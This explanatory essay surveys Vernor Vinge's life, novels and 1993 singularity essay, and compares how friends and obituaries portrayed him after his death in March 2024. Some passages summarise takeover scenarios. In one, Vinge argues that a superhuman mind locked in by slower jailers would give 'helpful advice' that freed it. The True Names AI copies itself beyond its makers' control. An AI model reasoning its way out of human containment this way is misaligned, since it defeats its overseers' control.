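# How Vernor Vinge was remembered and reassessed after his death in March 2024

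## Who Vernor Vinge was and what he had said about machine intelligence

Vernor Vinge (1944–2024) was an American mathematician, computer scientist and science-fiction novelist. He gave the name "technological singularity" to the point at which greater-than-human intelligence appears and existing models can no longer predict human affairs. In 1993 he predicted that this would happen within thirty years. He died on 20 March 2024, a year after that period ended. His friends and fellow novelists wrote about him, and because AI was improving fast at the time, so did newspapers, AI researchers and transhumanists (who favour using technology to overcome human biological limits, including ageing and death). Most assumed their readers knew his books and the prediction.

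### Life and awards

Vinge was born in Waukesha, Wisconsin, on 2 October 1944. He studied mathematics at Michigan State University and took his doctorate in the subject at the University of California San Diego in 1971. A science-fiction blog's *a tribute to vernor vinge* (2024) puts the doctorate in computer science, but other accounts give mathematics, and his thesis was on conformal maps, which are mathematical functions that preserve angles locally but not necessarily lengths. He taught at San Diego State University from 1972, first mathematics and then computer science, until he retired in 2000 to write full-time. He was married to Joan D. Vinge, also a science-fiction writer, from 1972 to 1979.

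He won five Hugo Awards, which members of the World Science Fiction Convention vote on each year. *In Memoriam* (2024), a notice from SFWA, the American association of science-fiction and fantasy writers, lists the winning works: two novellas, "Fast Times at Fairmont High" and "The Cookie Monster", and three novels, *Rainbows End*, *A Fire Upon the Deep* and *A Deepness in the Sky*. After his last novel, in 2011, he published only two very short pieces, both in the journal *Nature*, a silence that SF Encyclopedia's *Vinge, Vernor* describes with regret. He died at 79 in an assisted living facility in the La Jolla area of San Diego. His editor, James Frenkel, gave the cause as Parkinson's disease in the New York Times obituary, which Artdaily republished as *Vernor Vinge innovative science fiction novelist dies at 79*.

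### The 1983 article and the fiction

Vinge came to the singularity partly through a difficulty in plotting his stories. The hero of "Bookworm, Run!" (1966), one of his first published stories, is a chimpanzee whom experimenters have raised to human intelligence. Decades later, he said of his early work that he had tried to extrapolate technology in a straightforward way and found himself "precipitated over an abyss". He thought writers meet this problem whenever they consider minds greater than their own.

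By his own account he first used the phrase "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982. He told the story in a 2001 interview, which SF Dictionary's *Singularity* quotes along with the key passage of the article that followed. That article, about 900 words long, appeared in January 1983 in *Omni*, a popular science magazine. Vinge, in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, calls it his "first in-print fling at the Singularity". (Locus' *Vernor Vinge (1944-2024)* (2024), an obituary in the field's trade magazine, credits his 1993 paper with introducing the concept, which is ten years too late.)

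Vinge wrote in *Omni* that humans would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then reach a kind of singularity, "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". He took the word from mathematics and physics. Vinge (2005) explained in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* that a singularity in mathematics is a place where some regularity breaks down, without anything necessarily becoming infinite. In physics, it is a place where the rules change and what lies beyond is harder to know. He later told Reason magazine that events after the singularity are "as unimaginable to us as opera is to a flatworm".

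In the rest of the passage, Vinge said that the singularity already "haunts" science-fiction writers because it rules out any realistic story about an interstellar future. An author who wants to set a story more than a century ahead has to put a nuclear war in between, to slow progress enough for the world to stay intelligible. The passage is about what people can foresee and does not discuss harm to them.

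Vinge said in the 2001 interview that almost all his science fiction had dealt with the singularity, and several of the books named in the tributes seem to be ways around the obstacle he described in *Omni*. *True Names* (1981), the novella that made his reputation, slightly predates the term. Its hackers meet in a shared virtual world, an early version of cyberspace, where one of their colleagues seeks absolute power over the real world. In *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), a group of people travel into the far future inside "bobbles", fields that hold time still. They find that the human race is gone, and they have a murder to solve. The book implies, as SF Encyclopedia notes, that the human singularity took place in the interval they skipped, so Vinge never has to describe it.

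*A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992) deals with the obstacle through physics. Vinge divides the galaxy into four concentric Zones of Thought, each with its own limit on intelligence. Nothing can think in the Unthinking Depths at the core. Earth lies in the Slow Zone, where AI stays limited and nothing travels faster than light. In the Beyond, farther out, AI can be superhuman and ships can exceed the speed of light. The Transcend lies past the Beyond, and minds there come close to being gods. The plot centres on the Blight, a superhuman AI that has been dormant for five billion years. Human scientists unwittingly wake it, and it goes on to absorb millions of civilisations.

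*A Deepness in the Sky* (1999) takes place some 30,000 years earlier, in the Slow Zone. Two human expeditions clash above a planet of spider-like aliens, and one enslaves people by inducing a kind of autism that turns them into compulsive workers. In his 2005 talk, Vinge cited this novel as a picture of a future in which software fails to keep up with hardware, the singularity never happens, and people end up doing archaeology on programs thousands of years old. *Rainbows End* (2006) is set in a near-future San Diego with intelligence drugs, a cure for Alzheimer's disease and an internet that can project a three-dimensional figure almost anywhere. One character, Rabbit, may or may not be an AI.

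### The 1993 essay

The prediction comes from *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center co-sponsored in March 1993. "Within thirty years," Vinge (1993) wrote, "we will have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence." He expected the human era to end shortly afterwards. In the body of the paper he goes slightly further, predicting that superhuman intelligence will actually be created within thirty years, not just that the means will exist. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had already been making claims like this for thirty years, so Vinge added calendar dates: "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030."

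It matters which of these two predictions a commentator means, because the thirty years ended in March 2023 but the window runs until the end of 2030.

Vinge named four possible routes to superhuman intelligence. Engineers might build computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. Large computer networks might wake up, together with their users, as a single superhuman entity. The link between a person and a computer might become so close that the user counts as superhuman, or biologists might find ways to improve the human intellect directly. He wrote that the first three depended in large part on better hardware, and he added in a later annotated reprint that the fourth did too, indirectly. He based his predicted dates largely on the steady improvement of hardware up to 1993. He said much less about software. He expected developing it to be "a tricky process" with many false starts,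 so that self-aware machines would arrive only after hardware was much more powerful than a human brain.

Nobody knew how much computing power it would take to match the human brain. Vinge reported that at a 1992 workshop, a minority put the largest computers of the day within three orders of magnitude of the brain, and most participants expected parity in ten to forty years. Another minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than people assumed, which could make the gap as wide as ten orders of magnitude. If computing power doubles every eighteen months, the difference between those two estimates is about thirty-five years of progress, longer than the whole window in Vinge's forecast. He accepted that there might never be a singularity if the high figure was right, or if Roger Penrose's and John Searle's philosophical arguments against machine minds held. Hardware performance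 would then level off in the early 2000s, because people could not automate the design work needed for further improvement.

He expected it to come fast if it came at all, and he argued this by comparison with evolution. Natural selection tests changes in the world itself, one generation at a time. Humans can run "what if" experiments in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. A mind that ran such experiments faster still would be as far ahead of us as we are of natural selection, and it could make even more intelligent minds on an even shorter time scale.

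Vinge credited this last step to the statistician I. J. Good, who in 1965 called it an "intelligence explosion". Good reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine better than any human at all such activities could design better machines than humans can. Those machines could design still better ones, and machine intelligence would rise at a runaway pace. Good's term describes a process in machines, while Vinge's "singularity" is the point past which foresight fails, which Vinge thought people could also reach by changing themselves, though commentators often treat the two terms as synonyms. Vinge also thought Good had left out the most disturbing consequence, which was that a machine that intelligent would not be humanity's tool, "any more than humans are the tools of rabbits or robins or chimpanzees".

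Vinge thought nobcould prevent thinking machines from being built. He argued that every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a law against such machines only ensures that somebody else builds them first. Progress would continue even if every government understood the threat and was in "deadly fear" of it. He mostly asserted that rivalry would have this effect, rather than showing it. The only bans he mentioned came from fiction, and he did not consider whether rivals might inspect one another's laboratories.

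He gave more thought to containment, which the nanotechnology writer Eric Drexler had proposed, but he expected it to fail. If you were locked in your house by jailers who thought a million times more slowly than you, Vinge argued, then over some years of your own time you would surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set you free. He thought that building rules into the machine's mind, like Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, would fail for a different reason. Rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine less able than one without them, so competition would favour the more dangerous model.

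The prisoner in that example is only a human mind running quickly, which Vinge called "weak superhumanity". He thought most speculation about superintelligence went no further, and he was more interested in a mind different in kind. He suspected that a dog's mind run at very high speed for a thousand years would still not produce any human insight.

He thought things could get "pretty bad". The physical extinction of the human race was one possibility, he said, and perhaps not the most frightening. Superhuman minds might use human-level minds as components. Some of these might only process signals, while others might be quite like people but so devoted to a single task that in 1993 they would have been put in a mental hospital. Even the good outcome troubled him. People might become their own successors and live indefinitely, but a mind that never grew would come to resemble a repeating tape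 loop, and one that did grow might lose all fellow-feeling with the person it had been. He concluded that the new era was "too different to fit into the classical frame of good and evil".

### Intelligence amplification and the speed of takeoff

Vinge thought people could still choose the starting conditions, much as a small push can decide where an avalanche begins. So about a third of the essay deals with intelligence amplification, his term for raising human intelligence with computers, networks or biology instead of building a separate machine mind. He expected this to be easier, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems in making a human. His suggestions ranged from letting teams of humans and computers into chess tournaments to wiring nerves to silicon, which would help some stroke patients even at 100 bits a second. He wrote that the internet was moving fastest and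 might reach the singularity first.

Vinge hoped that amplifying human intelligence would also prove safer, but he admitted that he could not show it. One of his informal reviewers had warned that amplifying individuals would create a "rather sinister elite". Humans are also shaped by millions of years of deadly competition, and a machine designed from scratch might turn out kinder.

In a 2005 talk, Vinge asked how long the transition would take. AI researchers now call this passage from roughly human-level AI to far superhuman AI "takeoff". A soft (or slow) takeoff would last years, and people might never agree on when it began or ended. A hard (or fast) one might be over in less than 100 hours and give no obvious warning. Vinge saw many reasons for hope about a soft takeoff but hardly any about a hard one, which he could imagine as the climax of an arms race or as a side effect of "some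 random, innocent experiment". By then he saw a more modest use for intelligence amplification. It might not delay events, he said, but it might let researchers follow them closely enough to keep some control. His tone was cooler than in 1993, and he now called the singularity "not at all a sure thing", though still the most likely non-catastrophic future.

### March 2024

By the time Vinge died, these questions had moved from science fiction into ordinary politics. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022. In March 2023, the month in which Vinge's thirty years ran out, it released GPT-4, a stronger language model (a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next). GPT-4 could write working code, and OpenAI reported that it scored around the top tenth of candidates on a simulated bar exam. It also made up facts and lost track of long tasks, and it was plainly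 not the superhuman intelligence described in the 1993 essay. But language models were improving quickly. Google announced Gemini 1.5 in February 2024, and in early March Anthropic released Claude 3, which it reported to be ahead of GPT-4 on many standard tests. Concern about AI had also grown. An open letter of March 2023 asked laboratories to pause their largest training runs for six months. That May, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The European Parliament passed its AI Act a week before Vinge's death. Because Vinge had set a date for superhuman intelligence and named extinction as a possible result, an obituary of him was also partly about current events.

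People who wrote about Vinge described him as a prophet, a novelist or a founder, and often as more than one of these. Those who called him a prophet credited him with foreseeing cyberspace or the coming of superhuman machines. Those who wrote about him as a novelist were concerned with how good his books are and what other writers learned from them. Those who saw him as a founder credited him with starting concern about AI risk, the possibility that advanced AI causes catastrophe or human extinction. Two days after his death, SF Encyclopedia (2024) combined the first two roles, calling him "master of grand Space Opera and prophet of the Singularity". Assessing him as a prophet requires comparing the dates and details of his predictions with what happened, while assessing him as a novelist requires reading the books. The claim that he was a founder depends on what others had written before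 1983 and on who took up the worry from him.

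## Two friends' tributes: David Brin and Brad Templeton

Much of what the press printed about Vinge in the days after his death came from a Facebook post by David Brin, a science-fiction writer and astrophysicist who was a close friend of his. Brin announced the death in that post on Wednesday 20 March 2024, and the next day he put a version on his blog, Contrary Brin, under the title "Vernor Vinge – the Man with Lamps on His Brows". Brad Templeton, an internet entrepreneur who had once worked with Vinge on an electronic edition of one of his novels, also wrote a tribute, but reporters used Brin's far more.

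### Brin's post

Brin thought that he and Vinge both served the art of the thought experiment. He calls it "gedankenexperimentation", after the German word, in the extracts from his Facebook post that File 770, a science-fiction news site, reprinted. A writer supposes that something about the world has changed and then works out what would follow. *A Fire Upon the Deep* is a good example, since most of its plot follows from the supposition that physics limits intelligence differently in different parts of the galaxy. Brin wrote that a love of this art held his circle of writers together although their politics varied widely. They called themselves the "Killer B's", a nickname that began with the surnames of Greg Bear, Gregory Benford and Brin. Octavia Butler guffawed when they inducted her, and Vinge was a full member although his surname doesn't begin with B.

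Brin then wrote that some people had accused Vinge of the "grievous sin" of optimism. He was joking, as he has argued against gloomy storytelling for years. *about DAVID BRIN*, on his own website, describes optimism as "much harder to dramatize than apocalypse". In a May 2024 blog post, *Science Fictional musings, a roundup and some preens!*, he blamed lazy screenwriting for the gloom of popular films. He argued that a thriller is easy to plot if the police are useless and the neighbours are sheep, and that generations of such films have helped to turn their audiences into "sullen pessimists". "Optimist" is therefore about the highest praise Brin has to give, and it also puts Vinge on his side of the argument.

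He meant this in a fairly narrow sense, writing that Vinge's stories often show people overcoming the problems in front of them and then meeting new ones. He recalled that Vinge liked to ask "What if we succeed?" and then ask whether anyone thought that would be the end of it. In *Rainbows End*, for example, medicine cures the main character, Robert Gu, of Alzheimer's disease and reverses much of his ageing. But society has moved on without him, and he has to go back to high school to learn how to live in it.

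Brin also told readers that Vinge had been under care for progressive Parkinson's disease and declining since November, according to Reactor, an online science-fiction magazine. In *escaping realtime* (2024), a thread on the discussion site MetaFilter, a commenter who posts as "cstross" cited Brin as saying that Vinge had been ill for some years. The commenter advised readers not to hope for one last novel, because chronic illness makes it very hard to concentrate on writing fiction. Illness may therefore account for part of the long silence after Vinge's last novel in 2011, though nobody has said when it began to affect his work.

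In the Facebook post, Brin wrote about Vinge mainly as a novelist. He praised his command of language, drama and character, and named the implications of science last. The title of the blog version already hinted at prophecy by calling Vinge a man with lamps on his brows, an image of someone who can see ahead. By May, Brin was emphasizing Vinge's foresight. He called him a "prophetic author" who had foreseen, decades early, many implications of the internet, genetic engineering, AI and the singularity, and singled out *True Names* for anticipating the trouble people would have with identity and accountability. Brin and others had held a memorial in April, and they hoped to endow a yearly Vernor Vinge lecture on plausible futures, which San Diego's two public universities would take turns hosting.

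The word "implications" matters in that list because Vinge did not predict the existence of artificial intelligence or the internet. Researchers had been calling their field artificial intelligence since 1956, and the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, was twelve years old when *True Names* came out. Brin's better example is identity. In *True Names*, the hackers hide their legal names from one another and the government, because anyone who learns a hacker's true name has power over him. Vinge had worked out what living with networks might be like when very few people used one.

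### How the post spread

Brin's statement that Vinge "enthralled millions with tales of plausible tomorrows" was quoted especially widely. The phrase appeared in The New York Times, the entertainment-news site Deadline, Reactor and Popular Science's *Vernor Vinge, influential sci-fi author who warned of AI 'Singularity,' has died*. The technology site Ars Technica quoted the whole sentence, and Slashdot's *Vernor Vinge, Father of the Tech Singularity, Has Died At Age 79* (2024) repeated it from there for an audience of programmers. The journalist Andrew Liptak quoted Brin directly from Facebook in *RIP Vernor Vinge*.

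The economics blogger Noah Smith, in Noahpinion's *Go read some Vernor Vinge*, told anyone looking for tributes to start with Brin's. File 770's notice consisted largely of Brin's words and a list of awards. It went viral, according to the site's *Top 10 stories for March 2024* (2024), and was the site's most-read story that month, ahead of the announcement of that year's Hugo finalists.

These outlets generally named Brin as the source, but a reader who saw the same phrase in four or five places could easily mistake one friend's sentence for a general verdict. In the line under its headline, Popular Science also used his verb without quotation marks or any mention of him, writing that Vinge's visions "enthralled and influenced generations of writers and tech industry leaders".

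Popular Science and Ars Technica both relied on Brin for the news of the death and its cause. That isn't a problem for these facts, because Brin was close to Vinge and the New York Times got the cause separately from Vinge's editor. The evidence for "millions" of readers is weaker. Brin added in May that the novels and stories had appeared in more than 25 languages, which makes a very large readership likely but doesn't establish its size. A national newspaper repeated the phrase without adding any evidence for it.

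The borrowing distorted Brin's remark about optimism most. Brin had written, jokingly, that some people accused Vinge of optimism. *Vernor Vinge, who coined the term technological singularity* (2024), a thread on the reasoning and AI discussion forum LessWrong, opens with a long extract from Ars Technica. The extract turns the joke into a plain report that Vinge "remained optimistic about humanity's technological future", citing Brin as the authority. Popular Science worked from the same Facebook post but said in its headline that Vinge had "warned". Neither Ars Technica nor Popular Science had separate testimony about his outlook. Both relied on Brin's joke and a famous essay, but weighted them differently.

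### Templeton's case for the greatest science-fiction writer

Brad Templeton (2024) gave his verdict in the title of his tribute, *Vernor Vinge, the greatest SF writer, 1944-2024*. He knew how Vinge worked from producing a hypertext edition of *A Fire Upon the Deep* with him soon after the book came out. The edition included the notes Vinge had made for himself while writing. Templeton also noted that the surname has two syllables, "Vin-gee".

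Templeton began with Vinge's three Hugos for best novel, though Robert Heinlein had won four and, by Templeton's count, two other writers also had more than Vinge. He allowed that some people might prefer other writers' prose. He based his case on Vinge's exploration of "world-shaking ideas", which he thought was the purpose of science fiction and something nobody did as well as Vinge. His examples were radical political theories, the singularity, virtual reality and cyberspace in *True Names*, networks and superhuman minds in *A Fire Upon the Deep*, and wearable computers in *Rainbows End*.

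Readers who value novels mainly for their ideas may well agree with Templeton, but he gives those who read for characters or prose no reason to. In what is almost certainly his comment under File 770's notice, Templeton more or less admitted this by ranking Vinge first for "what I want SF to do". Grief may also have led him to make a stronger claim. In *My interview with Vernor Vinge* (2012), he had called Vinge "perhaps the greatest writer of hard SF and computer-related SF today". (Hard SF is science fiction that tries to stay within known science.) By 2024 he had dropped the "perhaps" and no longer limited the claim to living writers or to hard and computer-related SF.

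That 2012 post announced a visit to Google, which Templeton recounts in his tribute. He had invited Vinge north to speak at Singularity University, a Silicon Valley school for people interested in fast-moving technologies, where Templeton chaired the computing programme. On the way, Templeton took him to Google and interviewed him on camera in front of a crowd of employees. Vinge rode in one of the company's self-driving cars, a technology that features in *Rainbows End*. He also met the team behind Google Glass, spectacles with a small display that put information in the wearer's view. Templeton wrote that the project's leaders had given the team copies of *Rainbows End*, and that everyone was excited to meet "the man who had inspired them".

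If the story is right, it complicates Vinge's standing as a prophet. People in the novel see computer images laid over the world around them, and Glass was a step in that direction. But if the engineers read the book before they built the device, the likeness is partly due to Vinge's influence and counts for less as a successful forecast. *Vinge's Singular Vision*, a review published in MIT Technology Review in 2006 when the novel came out, raised this possibility. It asked whether Vinge would affect how the technology developed and answered that he had done so before. Templeton arranged the visit, so he is a good witness to the enthusiasm, but he did not name any feature of Glass that came from the novel. Handing out the book shows that the team's leaders liked its vision, but they may have held that vision already.

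The products themselves had a mixed record. In March 2024, *a tribute to vernor vinge*, written by science-fiction bloggers, described augmented-reality goggles and driverless cars as still to come. This was too cautious about the cars, since Waymo was already carrying paying passengers without a driver in Phoenix and San Francisco. It was right about the goggles, as Google had given up on Glass a year earlier and hardly anyone wore a display in the street.

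Templeton also reminded readers that although the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil, who published *The Singularity Is Near* in 2005, had named Singularity University, the name and the concepts came from Vinge's 1993 essay. The name was Vinge's, but it dates from ten years before that essay. Templeton thought it "only fair" for Vinge to speak to the students, and Vinge's own list of his talks includes the one he gave them in 2012, titled "Group Minds". Kurzweil himself credited Vinge with "some really key insights into the singularity very early on" in a 2005 interview that Ars Technica quoted in its obituary.

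Despite the talk of Vinge as the greatest writer, Templeton said little about the novels' literary qualities. He admired them for ideas that engineers later took up, and so portrayed Vinge mainly as a prophet who had also won prizes for his novels. He came closer than Brin to describing Vinge as the founder of concern about AI risk, but only in a clause noting that the 1993 essay dealt with both the "potential and risk" of an intelligence explosion, before he turned to how thrilled the students were.

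### Was Vinge an optimist?

The strongest evidence for Brin's word is in Vinge's fiction. In *A Fire Upon the Deep*, humans have spread across the galaxy, and a File 770 reader remarked after Vinge's death that the idea of humanity having a future at all now seemed "very brave". In *Rainbows End*, old people get well and families find room for them. A LessWrong commenter who had met Vinge several times called that book "extremely optimistic" and mourned both Vinge and his optimism. Vinge's 2005 talk also supports Brin's word, because Vinge found many reasons for hope if the transition to superhuman AI took years.

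When Vinge said in that talk that the singularity was the most likely non-catastrophic future, though, he was comparing it only with other futures in which no catastrophe happens. Someone who thought a catastrophe quite likely could still agree with him.

The main evidence on the other side is the 1993 essay, in which Vinge expected the human era to end and named extinction as one possible result. Templeton closed his tribute by wondering whether some future AI might rebuild Vinge's mind from his writings and videos, and whether it would get "the mischief in his smile". It is a fond thought, but in 1993 Vinge had misgivings about minds that live indefinitely.

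The novels have their own dark side. A reviewer of *Rainbows End* in the Los Angeles Review of Books pointed out that a terrorist in the book's world can hire experts online and have automated laboratories in San Diego make a bioweapon, while the Department of Homeland Security watches all data traffic. According to the LessWrong commenter, Vinge used to joke that readers missed the absent apostrophe in the title, which turns it from a place where one finds treasure into a sad statement of fact. Critics at SF Encyclopedia write of "the essential chill of his vision". In *Omniveillance and Ubiquitous Law Enforcement*, Brin (2015) had himself placed Vinge beside George Orwell among writers who thought technology might strengthen future tyrants, and credited him with showing that surveillance of everyone could lead to enforcement of every law.

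Much of the disagreement goes away once we specify what Vinge was optimistic about. He was confident that people would solve very hard technical problems, but far less sure that they would like the result. "What if we succeed?" fits both his confidence and his doubt. It also fits the 1993 essay, in which the danger comes from the success of AI research. Brin's remark is a fair description of the stories. Ars Technica went further than Brin by describing Vinge as optimistic about humanity's technological future, which is hard to reconcile with the essay.

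In the May post, Brin praised "self-preventing prophecies", dark stories such as *Dr. Strangelove* and *Nineteen Eighty-Four* that alarmed people enough to help them avoid what the stories showed. An optimist can write such a story because he expects people to listen, but Brin did not put Vinge's work among them. Vinge's view in 1993 also fits poorly with one of Brin's tests for a useful warning, which is whether people might do something to prevent the danger. Vinge thought that nothing would prevent superhuman machines if they were possible at all.

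## The press obituaries

Vinge's friends wrote mostly for people who already knew his books, but reporters had to explain him to readers who might never have heard of him. In March 2024 the quickest way to do that was to mention AI, though reporters differed in how much they emphasized it. Richard Sandomir's New York Times obituary, which Artdaily republished on 30 March, put cyberspace first. Popular Science and Ars Technica, which published sooner, emphasized the singularity much more.

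### The New York Times

In his first sentence, Sandomir introduced Vinge as a mathematician and prolific novelist who gave readers an early glimpse of cyberspace in a novella and "soon after that" hypothesized that AI would outstrip human intelligence. He kept to that order in the obituary's 26 paragraphs, about ten of which deal with the fiction and nine with the singularity. The rest cover Vinge's life and death.

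Sandomir credited Vinge with inventing the "Other Plane", the shared virtual world of *True Names*, in 1981, but not with the word "cyberspace", which William Gibson introduced a year later in his story "Burning Chrome" and made popular with the 1984 novel *Neuromancer*. Sandomir also quoted a 2001 article from his own paper by the technology reporter Katie Hafner, who wrote that the novella's pseudonymous characters and other features of online life had come to seem "almost ho-hum", and that in retrospect the book looked "prophetic". Vinge's reputation as a prophet therefore predated ChatGPT by two decades and came from his depiction of online life.

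Vinge had told Hafner how he got the idea. In the late 1970s, while teaching courses on networks and operating systems, he used an early instant-messaging program called Talk. One day he and another user each tried to work out the other's name. Vinge eventually gave up and said he had to go, claiming to be a "personality simulator" that would give itself away if it kept talking. Afterwards he realized that he had "just lived a science fiction story".

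Sandomir told this anecdote near the end, well away from his plot summary, in which the government catches a hacker and forces him to help stop a threat from another hacker. He left out the twist, which makes Vinge's joke to a stranger the book's central danger. CoinDesk's *Remembering ‘True Names’ Author Vernor Vinge* (2024), a column on a cryptocurrency news site, revealed that the trouble comes from an AI "personality simulator" that the National Security Agency built and that copies itself and absorbs the information in databases around the world.

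The twist in *True Names* makes it harder to divide Vinge's work as Sandomir did, with cyberspace first and AI afterwards. The novella, published two years before the *Omni* article, has an AI that escapes its makers' control. This AI is a more familiar kind of danger than the one in the 1993 essay, since the characters can find the program and fight it. But Vinge was writing about dangerous AI from the start of his fame, which readers will miss if they know the novella only as an early picture of cyberspace.

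Sandomir interviewed James Frenkel, who had edited nearly all of Vinge's work since 1981, and exchanged emails with John Carroll, a colleague in San Diego State's computer science department and the executor of Vinge's estate. He did not quote an AI researcher on the forecast.

Frenkel used "singularities" for the superintelligent beings that live in the Transcend, the outermost of the galactic zones in *A Fire Upon the Deep*. He called them "entities of pure thought", some beneficent and some malevolent. Vinge called them Powers in the novel, and in his nonfiction he used "singularity" for a point in history. Frenkel's division into good and bad also fits the novel, which has an enemy in the Blight, better than it fits the essay Vinge wrote about the real future a year later. In the essay, he thought the new era would be too strange to describe in terms of good and evil.

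Carroll wrote that Vinge enjoyed teaching and his students liked him, but he gave it up because he could find time to write only between semesters, mainly in the summer. Other people could teach his courses, Carroll reasoned, while the "increased flow of novels and ideas was irreplaceable". Vinge published only two novels in the 24 years after he retired, *Rainbows End* and *The Children of the Sky*, but he also published some very good shorter work. Three of his five Hugos were for fiction published after he left the university.

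Sandomir relied on Peter Schwartz's Wired review of *A Fire Upon the Deep* for a judgement of the novels. Schwartz wrote that nobody since Gibson had offered "so rich a diet of new ideas". Schwartz, a professional futurist, founded the consultancy Global Business Network with several partners, including Stewart Brand, who reviewed *Rainbows End* for MIT Technology Review. Two technology magazines had therefore had futurists review Vinge's novels, and both reviewers admired them for much the same reason as Templeton did. Schwartz's review supports Sandomir's description of Vinge as innovative, but Sandomir's readers learned little about what the books are like to read.

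The picture shows Vinge in August 2008 outside the Geisel Library at the University of California San Diego. In *Rainbows End*, a company shreds that library's books to digitize them, and Robert Gu joins a plot to stop it. The choice of picture was apt, though perhaps by accident, since Sandomir mentioned the novel only as a Hugo winner.

### Had the forecast come true?

Sandomir and Popular Science both quoted the thirty-year prediction from the 1993 essay but reached nearly opposite conclusions. Sandomir wrote that the prediction "has not come true", but that AI had advanced so quickly that some people feared it would replace them. Popular Science wrote that Vinge's visions had "arguably borne out almost to the exact year".

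Popular Science's evidence was the AI industry's recent progress. Progress did become very fast about thirty years after the essay, but Vinge had predicted superhuman intelligence, not just rapid progress towards it. Popular Science more or less conceded the difference two paragraphs later, when it said that many critics had argued, "often convincingly", that true artificial general intelligence (AI able to do most intellectual work as well as people can) was still out of reach or even impossible. That contradicts its claim that the forecast had come true almost to the year.

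Sandomir's verdict is better, but the sentence he quoted doesn't fully support it. That sentence gives a date only for the *means* to create superhuman intelligence, and those means could have existed in 2023 even though no superhuman machine did. The stronger version of the forecast had plainly failed, though, and the human era had not ended.

Neither obituary mentioned Vinge's 1993 forecast range of 2005 to 2030, which had more than six years left when he died. CoinDesk did give a range, 2020 to 2040, but cited no source. Those dates make Vinge look more cautious than he was in 1993 and extend his deadline by ten years.

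Sandomir's remark about people who fear that AI will replace them probably refers to jobs. He could have supported it from Vinge's essay, where Vinge wrote that machines would take over higher and higher levels of work as the singularity approached, and that the old predictions of technological unemployment would finally come true. This forecast was nearer and more ordinary than the end of the human era, and readers in 2024 could have compared it with their own experience.

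Sandomir finished with the reasoning behind the dates. In a 2000 interview on the NPR programme *Fresh Air*, Vinge said he had drawn partly on Moore's Law, the observation by Gordon Moore, later a founder of Intel, that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at regular intervals. Moore first put the interval at one year and later changed it to two. Vinge reasoned that if the doubling continued, computers would reach a "crossover point" at which they became as intellectually powerful as people.

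The crossover date depends heavily on how far computers start behind the brain. One minority at the 1992 workshop estimated a thousandfold gap, which would take about ten doublings to close, or twenty years at Moore's later rate. The other minority estimated a ten-billionfold gap, which would take about 33 doublings, or 66 years. Starting from 1993, the crossover would come in 2013 or 2059. Transistor counts are only a rough guide to computing power, and the largest machines improved faster than single chips, but the calculation shows why Vinge could be confident about the trend and still need a window of 25 years.

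He also added a condition, "assuming someone can program them", and Sandomir ended the obituary with those words. By 2024 this was the more interesting part of the argument, because language models had gained their abilities from training on text rather than from instructions written by engineers.

The CoinDesk column drew on an afterword to *True Names* by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. Minsky expected that programming as people knew it would end, and that people would find better ways to tell computers what they wanted done than writing out procedures in detail. He also thought the novella was about "how we cope with things we don't understand", and CoinDesk applied this to language models, which are black boxes even to the researchers who build them. The two remarks are connected, because if nobody writes out the steps by which a program works, nobody can read them afterwards to find out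 why it did something. Vinge's hardware curve does not reflect this difficulty, and neither Sandomir nor Popular Science raised it.

### Only machines

The obituaries described the singularity fairly consistently. Sandomir defined it as the point at which machines match and then exceed human intelligence. CoinDesk called it the moment when AI surpasses human intelligence, and Popular Science wrote that it would probably come from AI. TheWrap, an entertainment-news site, shortened it to "an artificial intelligence singularity".

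Vinge's idea was broader than Sandomir's definition, since only one of Vinge's four routes to superhuman intelligence relies on machines alone. Two paragraphs after giving that definition, Sandomir quoted a line from *Omni* that contradicts it, in which Vinge said that it would make little difference to the result whether the work was "cast in silicon or DNA".

The omission of the 1993 essay's section on intelligence amplification is understandable, since AI was in the news and brain implants mostly weren't. But without that section, Vinge seems to have predicted that machines would overtake us and offered no advice.

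CoinDesk came closest to restoring the advice. It quoted Vinge as saying that "we have the freedom to establish initial conditions" and concluded that how people build a technology matters. It then praised Satoshi Nakamoto, the pseudonymous inventor of Bitcoin, for starting the cryptocurrency industry "on the right foot". Vinge meant something very different, although a writer for that audience had good reason to care about a novella in which people protect themselves by hiding their names.

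CoinDesk's next claim, that technology is a tool and a means to an end, as "Vinge may argue", is harder to defend. Vinge wrote that the superintelligent machines he was famous for predicting would not be humanity's tools.

CoinDesk also called Vinge "an eternal optimist". It suggested that both effective altruists trying to align AI with human interests and "effective accelerationists", who want technology to advance faster, might share his outlook. (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and some of its members prioritize AI risk.) Vinge's views would have fit awkwardly with either group's. He thought competition would defeat attempts to hold AI back, which accelerationists might like to hear, but he also listed human extinction among the possible results.

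In *Vernor Vinge (1944–2024), cyberspace pioneering sci-fi author*, a notice on the obituary site Legacy.com, Eric San Juan took the darker view, writing that Vinge had "warned" about technology and AI passing beyond human control. The Popular Science headline used the same verb, and San Juan sent his readers there for the full obituary, so the two probably don't count as independent judgements. Both also printed the title of *Rainbows End* with an apostrophe, a mistake Vinge used to joke about.

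San Juan did find a quotation that conveys Vinge's temperament, hopeful but openly uncertain, better than either "warned" or "optimist". In a 2012 interview with the website Education Futures, Vinge said that before 1984 people had generally seen computers as George Orwell did, as instruments of tyranny, and that afterwards they had great visions of computers setting people free. He thought the second view had proved right in large parts of the world. "I'm putting my bets on liberty," he said, but he added that it wasn't an obvious win either way. He was talking about governments and communications rather than superhuman minds, so the remark can't settle what he expected from AI.

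### From Vinge to OpenAI

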